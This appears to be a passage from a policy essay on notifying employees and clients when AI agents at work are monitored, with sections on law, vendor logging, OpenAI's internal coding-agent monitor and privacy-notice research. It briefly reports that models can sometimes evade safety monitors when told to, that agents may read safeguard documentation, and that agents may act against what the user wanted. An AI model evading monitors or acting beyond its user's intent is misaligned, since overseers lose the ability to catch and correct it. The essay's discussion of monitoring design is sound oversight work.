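The legal protection that employers get from giving notice carries over, within limits, to the firm using an AI agent and to the agent's developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Employers Must Notify Employees of Monitoring or Interception of Email* (2021) quotes "help to avoid lawsuits" as one of the stated aims of the state's notice rule. A signed notice may protect the firm if an employee sues, but the employee can't give up a client's rights. A firm focused mainly on its own legal protection may therefore collect signatures from staff and neglect the people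 whose files are at risk.

### Signatures, posters and changes

The firm can ask staff to sign a notice about agent monitoring, as it would for email, and include similar information in its engagement letters to clients. It can't realistically collect signatures from everyone on its clients' payrolls. Asking the agent to acknowledge a notice would achieve nothing, because nobody could hold the agent to its acknowledgment.

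Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law* notes that the statute does not specify whether the posted notice should be physical or electronic. Clients and employees working from home would not see a poster in the office. A notice about an agent would be better placed on the screen where an employee starts a task and on the page where a client uploads documents. Some tasks are scheduled to run at night, when nobody is at the screen, so the employee should see the notice when setting up the schedule.

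Advance notice of changes to monitoring carries over almost intact. It matters even more with AI products, because a supplier can change the monitoring at thousands of companies with one update.

Microsoft (2026) made such a change to Insider Risk Management, a tool that companies use to detect data theft and other threats from their own people. On 8 May it told administrators that analysts would be able to read employees' AI prompts, and the replies, when these were linked to a sign of risk. The tool hides employees' names until an authorised analyst reveals them. Microsoft turned the feature on by default, with a preview starting that month, and listed "No impact to users". Its suggestions for preparing included informing the analysts and updating internal documents, but not informing the employees whose prompts the analysts would read. Microsoft may have meant only that nothing would change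 on employees' screens. Even so, an employee who had relied on an earlier description of who could read their prompts would have been wrong from that month on, unless the employer told them about the change.

### Consultation

A UK employer that decides not to ask for workers' views before introducing monitoring should record and explain that decision, according to Wiggin, a law firm. AI developers can also consult, as Anthropic did for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

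Anthropic reports that it built the system with feedback from customers' "security, product, compliance, and delivery teams". This feedback shaped the system. For example, customers can choose to review flags themselves. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what a bank would need. Help Net Security quotes the group's president, Scott DePasquale, on one of the questions they settled: "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

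A bank clerk whose prompts the system scans would also have views on that question. Anthropic doesn't mention consulting such employees, and the security and compliance teams it did consult are the ones likely to investigate them. The customers had enough bargaining power to change the outcome, as in a works council negotiation, but a works council represents the people under surveillance.

A developer with millions of users can't negotiate with each of them, and one customer's employees have no right to set the safeguards for the others. But the operator can consult its staff about whatever it controls, such as who receives alerts, how long it keeps transcripts and whether managers may use them in appraisals. The accountancy firm could do this in a few meetings.

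### Proportionality and secret monitoring

The ICO (2023) expects employers to have a clear purpose for monitoring and to use "the least intrusive means" of achieving it. A manager who read every message from every employee would probably fail this test, yet a developer's monitor may read every session. Each reading is less intrusive if software does it and people see only what it flags, but automation also makes it practical to read everything, including personal questions that employees ask the agent at lunchtime.

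Proportionality therefore carries over, but with more attention to what happens after the scan. Besides keeping fuller logs of riskier work, the firm could send a manager only the category of an alert and let a trained reviewer read the transcript. It could also limit which folders the agent can open, which protects clients from both the agent and the monitor. The firm and the developer have to judge proportionality together, because the firm knows how sensitive its files are and the developer knows how the monitor works.

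Employers' practice of covertly monitoring an employee they suspect of wrongdoing carries over to AI agents, with its usual conditions. If the firm has good reason to think someone is using the agent to copy client files for a competitor, it could examine that person's sessions without warning, as it could their email, provided the search is narrow and brief. This exception does not justify keeping a developer's general scan secret, because that scan covers everyone before there is any suspicion.

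A developer can secretly test an agent without first suspecting it of misbehaving. The developer can invent a client, give the agent a fake payroll file and see where the agent sends it, without reading any real person's data. But in a live session, the developer would also be observing a real employee and a real client, so the usual reasons for telling them would apply.

### When the agent's log is a record of the employee

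When an operator logs what an agent does, it also monitors the employee who used the agent. The log begins with the employee's request and records the time, the files and the wording.

According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, a company on the Claude Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of its employees' sessions with Cowork and Claude Code. The transcripts include the employee's prompts and the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results, but not its reasoning. Anthropic captures sessions as requests reach its servers, so an employee who searched their computer for monitoring software would find none. A separate feed records who did what and when, without the text, and keeps each record for six years. Some sessions are not covered, including those under zero data retention and Claude Code sessions run through Amazon Bedrock.

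Other suppliers offer employers similar access:

- ChatGPT users can lock a chat with a PIN, but OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* confirms that the employer's logs still include messages from locked chats. The logs last 30 days, and an employer can download them and keep them for longer.
- If an employee deletes a conversation with Google's Gemini app while the employer has a legal hold on it, Google (2026) hides it from the employee and keeps it visible to administrators of Vault, its tool for preserving and searching records.
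- Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's own agent for long office tasks, stores prompts and responses in the employee's mailbox. According to Microsoft, employers can search the full text for legal cases and run policies that look for harassment, threats and the sharing of sensitive information.

PINs and delete buttons give employees a specific reason to think that a conversation is private, but their effects vary by product. When a user deletes a chat in Claude, for example, the employer can still see that it existed but can't recover the text through the compliance interface. A general notice that "the company may monitor AI use" wouldn't correct the impression of privacy, so the firm needs to tell staff what locking and deleting do in the product they use.

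An agent's log can also make it look as if an employee did something they knew nothing about. When a scheduled Cowork task runs in the cloud, the record lists the agent as the session's owner and names the person who started it, who may have set up the schedule weeks earlier. People Managing People's *Do Your Employees Know They’re Working Alongside AI Agents?* describes a worse case at Outbuild, which makes construction scheduling software. Its agent booked a meeting with a customer on behalf of an employee, who learned about it from the customer. Managers had known about the agent, but the wider team had not, and repairing trust took weeks. Outbuild now requires the person whose name is on an action to know about it before it happens. Without such a rule, a manager who read the log might praise or blame the wrong person.

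Employee monitoring and agent monitoring increasingly overlap because companies use the same tools and teams for both. Microsoft (2026) extended Insider Risk Management from staff to agents on the grounds that agents "operate like human insiders", and a post on Microsoft's community site describes it as monitoring both. Alerts from Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can feed into the systems where security teams collect their other warnings. So an alert about an agent's mistake may go to the people who investigate employees for theft. They may be the best people to handle it, but staff should know in advance whether the firm can use agent logs for discipline or appraisal, or only for finding faults in the agent. The logs can also help employees by showing that the agent ignored their instructions.

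### How OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents

When OpenAI's staff use its coding agents, the company is developer, operator and employer at once. In March 2026, it gave details of a system that had been monitoring those agents for five months. IT Brief UK reports that within 30 minutes of the end of each session, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the entire conversation, including the employee's messages, the agent's reasoning and its tool results. It checks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with internal security and compliance rules, rates its severity, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

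Over those five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs. None of the real conversations triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, or at most about one in 10,000 if each run counts as one conversation. Many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and the alerts went to its safety oversight and security investigation teams. The article gives no figure for less severe alerts, so reviewers may have read more sessions. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, was not monitored.

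OpenAI argues that showing reviewers only the suspicious sessions limits how much of their colleagues' work they read. This does protect employees, who could also report an agent's misbehaviour through internal channels. The monitor flagged every case they reported, as well as others they had not. This suggests that the monitor catches the kind of problem employees notice, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary work.

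The article is much less informative about the staff whose sessions the monitor reads. It doesn't mention whether OpenAI notified them in advance, whether they are told when a reviewer opens their session, or whether a flag can count against them. A monitor that checks compliance with internal rules could easily produce evidence about employees as well as agents, particularly when an agent breaks a rule because someone asked it to.

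These questions now concern other companies' employees too. OpenAI says its monitoring of customers' use of GPT-6 Astra parallels its internal set-up, and it has called for similar safeguards to become standard wherever companies use coding agents internally. An employer that follows this advice would be introducing a system that reads its programmers' messages, and would owe them the notice that any other workplace monitoring requires.

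### Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act

Article 26(7) is the AI Act's workplace notice rule and one of the duties the EU has postponed. In the text published by the European Commission, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers "will be subject to the use" of a high-risk system.

Freshfields, a law firm, confirms that employers have no such duty for lower-risk systems, which would normally include the accountancy firm's agent. If the accountancy firm bought software that rated employees from their agent logs, Article 26(7) would probably entitle staff to learn that the software existed, but not which logs it read or who saw the scores. Freshfields also considers it unclear whether the article creates a separate duty or relies on existing national procedures for informing workers.

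Those procedures may do more for employees. The European Commission's *Recital 92* preserves employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers about decisions to use AI systems, and doesn't limit this to high-risk systems. It refers to a 2002 directive that covers businesses with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. A firm of 200 would normally be covered, and would have to consult workers on decisions likely to substantially change how they work. Having an agent take over client correspondence might well count, although adding the monitor alone might not. A provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

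### Should anyone tell the agent?

Employers often announce monitoring to change how people behave. In live work, a developer might welcome the same effect on an agent. If a warning made the agent check an address twice before sending a payroll file, the client would be safer. In testing, however, the developer may want to know what the agent does when nothing prompts it to be careful. If the agent behaved well after a warning, the developer would learn little about how it would act where no monitor was running.

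A developer can't rely on keeping agents unaware of monitoring, though, because agents can read notices written for people. An office agent may open the firm's monitoring policy while looking for something else, and IT Brief UK points out that coding agents inside an AI company can inspect the safeguards' documentation and code. Help pages may also end up in the data used to train later models. A developer that hid monitoring from users to keep agents from learning about it would wrong the users, and the agents would probably find out anyway.

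The sensible course is to tell people that monitoring exists, assume that agents may have this information too, and withhold the details of how the monitor decides. OpenAI found that a model can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to, which is a reason to protect those details and to test agents in simulations they cannot easily distinguish from real work.

Some people think developers should be candid with AI systems for other reasons. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it cares about being honest with the model but has to balance this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) makes a practical case. A model with its own goals might agree to reveal them in return for something it wanted, but only if it could believe the developer's offer, which would be difficult if the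 developer had routinely deceived its models.

Both arguments hold whether or not today's models have interests that a notice could protect. A sentence stating that monitoring takes place would satisfy much of both arguments and take almost no effort to add. The case for being honest with the agent is stronger when people are present. If a developer falsely told an agent that a live session was private, to test its behaviour, the agent might repeat this to an employee using it, who would believe it and act on it. Developers should therefore give such false assurances only in simulations with no real users.

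| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of changes | Yes | One software update can give new people access to prompts at many companies |
| Telling staff who can read records of their work | Yes | An agent's log is also a record of the employee who directs it |
| Covert monitoring on specific suspicion | Yes, for investigating a person | The usual limits still work, but they don't justify a secret scan of everyone |
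| Signed acknowledgement | With changes | Staff and clients can sign, but most people in the files cannot |
| Posted notice | With changes | It belongs where people start tasks or upload files, not on an office wall |
| Consultation before introduction | With changes | Staff can influence the firm's settings, but rarely the developer's monitor |
| Proportionality | With changes | The firm knows the files and the developer knows the monitor, so each has half the facts |
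| Warnings meant to deter | Not for the agent's mistakes | The employee didn't choose the action and needs information to correct it |
| Relying on the employee's agreement alone | No | An employee can't give up the rights of clients or people in their files |
| Acknowledgement by the monitored party | Not when that party is the agent | Nobody can hold an agent to a promise |

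## What form of notice do people read and understand?

The accountancy firm can collect signatures to prove that its staff received a notice about monitoring. Signatures don't show that anyone read the notice, and research on privacy policies suggests that few people would read it.

### How little people read

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visited in a year. The median policy on 75 popular sites was 2,514 words long, or about ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. They estimated that people visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day. This figure is rough because they had to extrapolate the yearly number of sites from weekly and monthly data, but even their lowest estimate of 181 hours is more than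 four working weeks. Skimming would also be slow, since the 212 participants in their test typically took about six minutes to find one simple fact in a policy.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone had to open the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Almost all agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, and 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney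 or another "redundant organ".

These participants thought they were evaluating a website and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. But people behave similarly with real companies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 users of software providers' sites in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

### Short, layered and well-timed notices

Shorter notices do better if people can't easily miss them. In *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) showed a fictitious fitness app to 2,274 people, who believed they were giving feedback on its design. Every privacy notice was under 60 words. Some participants had to click a link to see the notice, some saw one sentence of it at the bottom of each screen that described a feature, and some saw the whole notice on its own screen. A control group saw no notice. Everyone then answered eight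 questions about what the app did with data.

Only 16 of the 652 people who had to click the link to see the notice did so, and the group as a whole knew almost nothing more than people who had seen no notice. A notice spread across the feature screens added about one correct answer, and a notice on a separate screen added more than two. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to remember a notice better when it appeared beside the feature it described. They concluded that a notice may have to interrupt people to get their attention. Even with a separate screen, participants answered only about half of the questions correctly.

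People in the control group had to guess, and they tended to assume that the app protected their data. They got 2.8 answers right on average when that was true, but only 1.35 when the app did things such as sharing their location with advertisers. People who saw the notice on its own screen also remembered intrusive practices better than harmless ones. The accountancy firm should therefore begin its notice with what staff least expect, probably that a stranger may read a client's file.

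A layered notice puts a one-screen summary in front of a full policy. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, asked 749 people questions about a policy they had in front of them. Those with layered notices answered faster than those with ordinary policies, but made more mistakes about anything the summary left out. One summary explained how to turn off cookies without stating that the site used them, and only 69% of its readers realised that it did. Few people seemed to look beyond the first page. No format worked reliably. Across all formats, only 46% of participants correctly answered a question about telemarketing, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

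Making a short notice even shorter does not always help. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Gluck, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) found that short notices for fitness trackers could inform people, but that leaving out practices most users already expected sometimes made participants less aware of those practices and no more aware of the rest. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton) found that simpler notices and warning labels had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal. Staff who understand a notice may therefore still use the agent as before.

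Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* objects to an "obsession with size". Regulators, journalists and a customer's own lawyers need detail that most users will never read. The accountancy firm's IT manager similarly needs a fuller document than the staff do.

The timing of a notice also affects how well people remember it. In a 2015 experiment by Balebako and colleagues, participants remembered a notice better if they saw it while using an app than if they saw it in the app store. This supports the advice from researchers at Carnegie Mellon, RAND and Google that Campus Technology's *Research* (2016) summarises, which is to notify people when an app is about to use sensitive data as well as when they install it. For an office agent, a good time would be when an employee first connects it to a client folder or an email account. Repeating the notice before every task would probably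 fail, because people already readily approve an agent's permission prompts.

### What users of AI assistants believe

Many people suspect that others can see their conversations with AI, and tell it sensitive things anyway. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents generally doubted that the conversations would stay private. Still, nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third their finances.

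Their knowledge of specific practices is weaker. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in August, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% realised that law enforcement can subpoena those conversations. DuckDuckGo benefits from such findings because it sells itself on privacy, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Employees seem to be in a similar position. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites interviews from 2023 in which workers knew that chatbots carried risks but misunderstood them. Most of their employers had no formal policy, so the workers made up their own rules about what to type.

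About half of the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted an independent check that companies delete chats when they promise to. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* identifies Google's Gemini as the only assistant with a prominent on-screen warning, which tells users not to enter anything "you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This is a good short notice for consumers because it mentions a human reader and tells them what to do. But an accountant using an agent could not follow it, because nearly everything the agent needs for the job is confidential.

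Most of this research is about chatbots, and about training, sharing and deletion. It gives little idea of how many people who use agents at work know that a safety monitor reads their sessions.

### When notice makes people hold back

People who know about monitoring may avoid lawful activity because it could look suspicious, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one on Wikipedia after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about NSA internet surveillance. He studied 48 terrorism-related articles, including "car bomb" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Views fell by nearly 30%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports an even larger fall for subjects that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

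Penney separated a sudden change from a gradual one by fitting one trend line to the views before June 2013 and another to those afterwards, then measuring the gap between the lines at that point. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports a gap of more than 30%. Penney ran the same analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic to rule out a general decline.

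The Signpost also points out that combined figures for mobile and desktop views go back only to 2015. Some readers may therefore have disappeared from Penney's data by switching to their phones, though a gradual switch would not easily explain a sudden drop. A more serious problem is that the Boston Marathon bombing took place two months before the revelations, and fading interest in it could have exaggerated the fall. Page views also can't show why any particular reader stayed away.

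The size of the effect on Wikipedia is a poor guide to what would happen at the accountancy firm. Snowden exposed secret surveillance by a government, whereas the firm would tell its staff about monitoring by a supplier and by their own IT department. Employees have less to fear from a supplier than from a security agency, but they may worry more about a manager who can read their questions.

There is less evidence on AI assistants. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, argues that users censor themselves when they are unsure whether a conversation is confidential, but he bases his analysis on companies' policies and interfaces, not on an experiment. In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes a study in which some people posted less and showed less emotion once they knew their social media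 use was being monitored. The researcher expects a similar effect with AI assistants.

Some of this caution would be welcome, since the firm may prefer employees not to ask the office agent about their own medical problems. But an accountant who suspects a client of money laundering needs to research how laundering works, and might not do so if they thought the research was likely to be flagged. If Christakis is right that uncertainty causes the problem, the firm could reduce that uncertainty by stating which subjects staff are free to research.

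### When people take "monitored" to mean "safe"

A notice could also make people careless if they assume a monitor will catch whatever they miss. No study appears to have tested this directly with AI agents, so the evidence comes from related situations.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. They noticed far fewer of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability kept changing. This shows that people check a machine less after they have seen it work reliably. It is uncertain whether a sentence in a notice would have the same effect.

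Disclosing a conflict of interest can harm the people it is meant to protect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised allowed for the conflict, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure. A developer or operator might likewise feel that giving notice makes the user responsible for mistakes.

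Signs of protection can also mislead. McDonald and Cranor cite a study of TRUSTe, a scheme that certified websites' privacy practices, in which sites with the seal typically protected privacy less than sites without it. Evidence is mixed on whether a link to a privacy policy alone raises people's confidence in a website. Ebert and colleagues mention one experiment in which it did, but they found no such effect in their own.

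Research on AI suggests that a monitoring notice may lead people to check an agent's work less. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) cites a study in which people with positive attitudes towards AI failed to spot harmful leaks of private information in an agent's drafts. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey about the hidden instructions that companies give to chatbots, one respondent saw no risk in them because they "are designed to mitigate risk". Some people evidently treat a safeguard they can't see as protection, but neither finding shows that a monitoring notice reduces checking.

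A monitor's benefit could disappear if staff became slightly less careful. Suppose the firm's agent addresses 10 emails to the wrong person and staff catch 8 of them, so 2 go out. Adding a monitor that stops half of what staff miss would reduce that to 1. But if staff relax and catch only 5, an average of 2.5 go out, more than the 2 that went out without the monitor. The firm would be worse off with the monitor whenever staff caught fewer than 6. A notice should therefore tell staff that the monitor misses things and what they still have to check.

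### How information gets lost between developer and employee

Suppose the firm bought its agent from an accounting software supplier, which built it on another company's model and sells it under its own brand. The model's developer tells the supplier about the monitoring, the supplier tells the firm, and the firm tells its staff. If each passed on 80% of what it knew, only about 51% of the developer's information would reach the staff.

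The developer's name can easily fail to reach the people who use the agent. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) identifies four ways in which people picture where their data goes. In three of them, the data passes between the chatbot and its parent company. An employee who thinks like this would mistake the accounting software supplier for the parent company and look for answers in its privacy policy. EU data protection law requires a supplier that processes data on the firm's behalf to tell the firm about any other processors it uses, but that information is usually in a contract or on a web page that staff have no reason to open.

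Employees who know the developer's name still need the firm to tell them which terms apply, because the consumer policy they find online may not cover the firm's agent. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) notes, for example, that OpenAI automatically excluded enterprise customers from training, while individual users, including those who paid, had to opt out.

| Fact | Who can supply it | Where it may get lost |
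|---|---|---|
| Which model the agent uses | The software supplier | The product carries only the supplier's brand |
| What the monitor reads, how long the developer keeps it, who may review it | The developer | The supplier or the firm relies on an old version |
| Which settings and alerts are on | Whoever administers the account | The administrator never tells the staff |
| Who at the firm can read the logs, and what they may use them for | The firm | Nobody has decided |
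| A safeguard has just acted | The developer | The supplier's software doesn't display the message |
| A reviewer has opened a session | The developer | The record reaches IT but not the employee or the client |

The firm is usually the best source of notices for staff, even when the facts come from somebody else, because employees know whom to ask there. The exception is a message that a safeguard has just acted, which should appear on the agent's screen because an employee may be about to rely on the agent's answer.

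### Two specimen notices

The notices below are illustrations, not an agreed standard, and nobody has tested them. Alder AI is an invented developer that supplies the accountancy firm directly. The details are invented too, although most resemble arrangements that real companies have offered.

The first is a one-page statement from the developer to the firm.

| Alder AI's statement to the firm | Need it serves |
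|---|---|
| "How we monitor your agent. Version 4, 1 December 2026." | The firm can tell whether its own notice is out of date |
| "Your agent runs on our model, Alder 3." | Staff and clients can find the right company |
| "Our software reads every prompt, file, tool result and reply." | The firm can decide which files to keep away from the agent |
| "It looks for misuse by people, and for actions by the agent that nobody requested." | The firm can ask which of these a flag concerns |
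| "It does not cover our older interface. Use your own checks there." | The firm can fill the gap |
| "We delete prompts and outputs after 30 days. If a reviewer confirms misuse, we keep that session for up to a year. We keep data longer only if the law requires it." | The firm can make accurate promises to clients |
| "Our reviewers can open a session only after a flag. We tell you within two business days if they do." | The firm can object, and can inform the client |
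| "After a flag, we may block an answer, pause the agent or switch to an older model. Our response states which. Make sure your staff can see this." | Employees know what they are relying on |
| "A flag on the agent's behaviour does not count against the user." | Staff don't get the blame for the agent's mistakes |
| "We may suspend a user after a person confirms misuse. Without user identifiers, we may have to suspend your whole account." | The firm can stop one person's conduct from affecting everyone |
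| "Last quarter we wrongly flagged 5 in every 1,000 harmless sessions. We also miss real problems, so keep your approval steps." | The firm can plan for interruptions and won't rely too heavily on the monitor |
| "To contest a flag, write to appeals@alder.example. A person will reply within one working day." | The firm can get a mistake corrected before a deadline |
| "We will give you 30 days' notice before we change any of this." | The firm has time to tell its staff and clients |
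| "We have left out our signals, our thresholds and the share of sessions we review, because these could help people avoid detection." | The firm knows what is missing and why |

Alder also leaves out miss rates for particular subjects, because they would reveal where its monitor is weakest. It leaves out its reviewers' names because the firm can object to a review without them. Liability and international transfers belong in the contract.

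Notices need to use the word "may" carefully. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) criticises developers for using it ambiguously in their privacy policies, so that readers can't tell whether a company does something or only reserves the right to. Each "may" in Alder's statement depends on a stated event, such as a flag.

The firm's 111-word notice to its staff takes about half a minute to read. It should appear on its own screen when an employee first uses the agent, and again whenever the notice changes.

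| The firm's notice to staff | Need it serves |
|---|---|
| "Monitoring of the office agent" | Staff can see at once what the notice is about |
| "If software flags your session, a person at Alder AI may read it, including client files." | Staff learn first what they are least likely to expect |
| "Alder's software scans every session for misuse and for mistakes by the agent." | A flag need not feel like an accusation |
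| "It misses some mistakes, so check recipients and attachments before you approve an email." | Staff don't take monitoring as a reason to check less |
| "Our IT manager receives alerts and can read our log of your sessions." | Staff know who can see their work inside the firm |
| "We use the log to fix problems and investigate suspected misconduct, never for appraisals." | Staff know what could follow |
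| "You may research fraud, money laundering or anything else your work requires." | Staff don't avoid legitimate subjects |
| "Keep personal questions out of the agent." | Staff can protect their own privacy |
| "If the agent stops wrongly, call IT on extension 214." | Staff can get a mistake corrected |
| "Full details: [link]. Updated 1 December 2026." | Anyone who wants more can find it and check that it is current |

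The firm leaves storage periods out of the notice because employees can't do much about them while they work, though clients need to know them. It leaves out the false-positive rate so that staff don't start to dismiss every alert. It also leaves out switches to an older model because staff need to hear about those when they happen. The notice doesn't replace the fuller information that EU data protection law requires or the standard wording that employers must use in New York.

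Lorrie Cranor, who calculated the 244 hours with McDonald, argues in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) that companies should test what they write. The firm could do this cheaply by showing the notice to ten employees, taking it away and asking them who might read a flagged session. If a third of all staff would misunderstand the line about this, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten will. The firm could also give employees a draft email with the wrong recipient, and compare how many spot the mistake among those who have read the notice and those who haven't. This second test would need far more than ten people, so a developer with many customers is better placed to run it.
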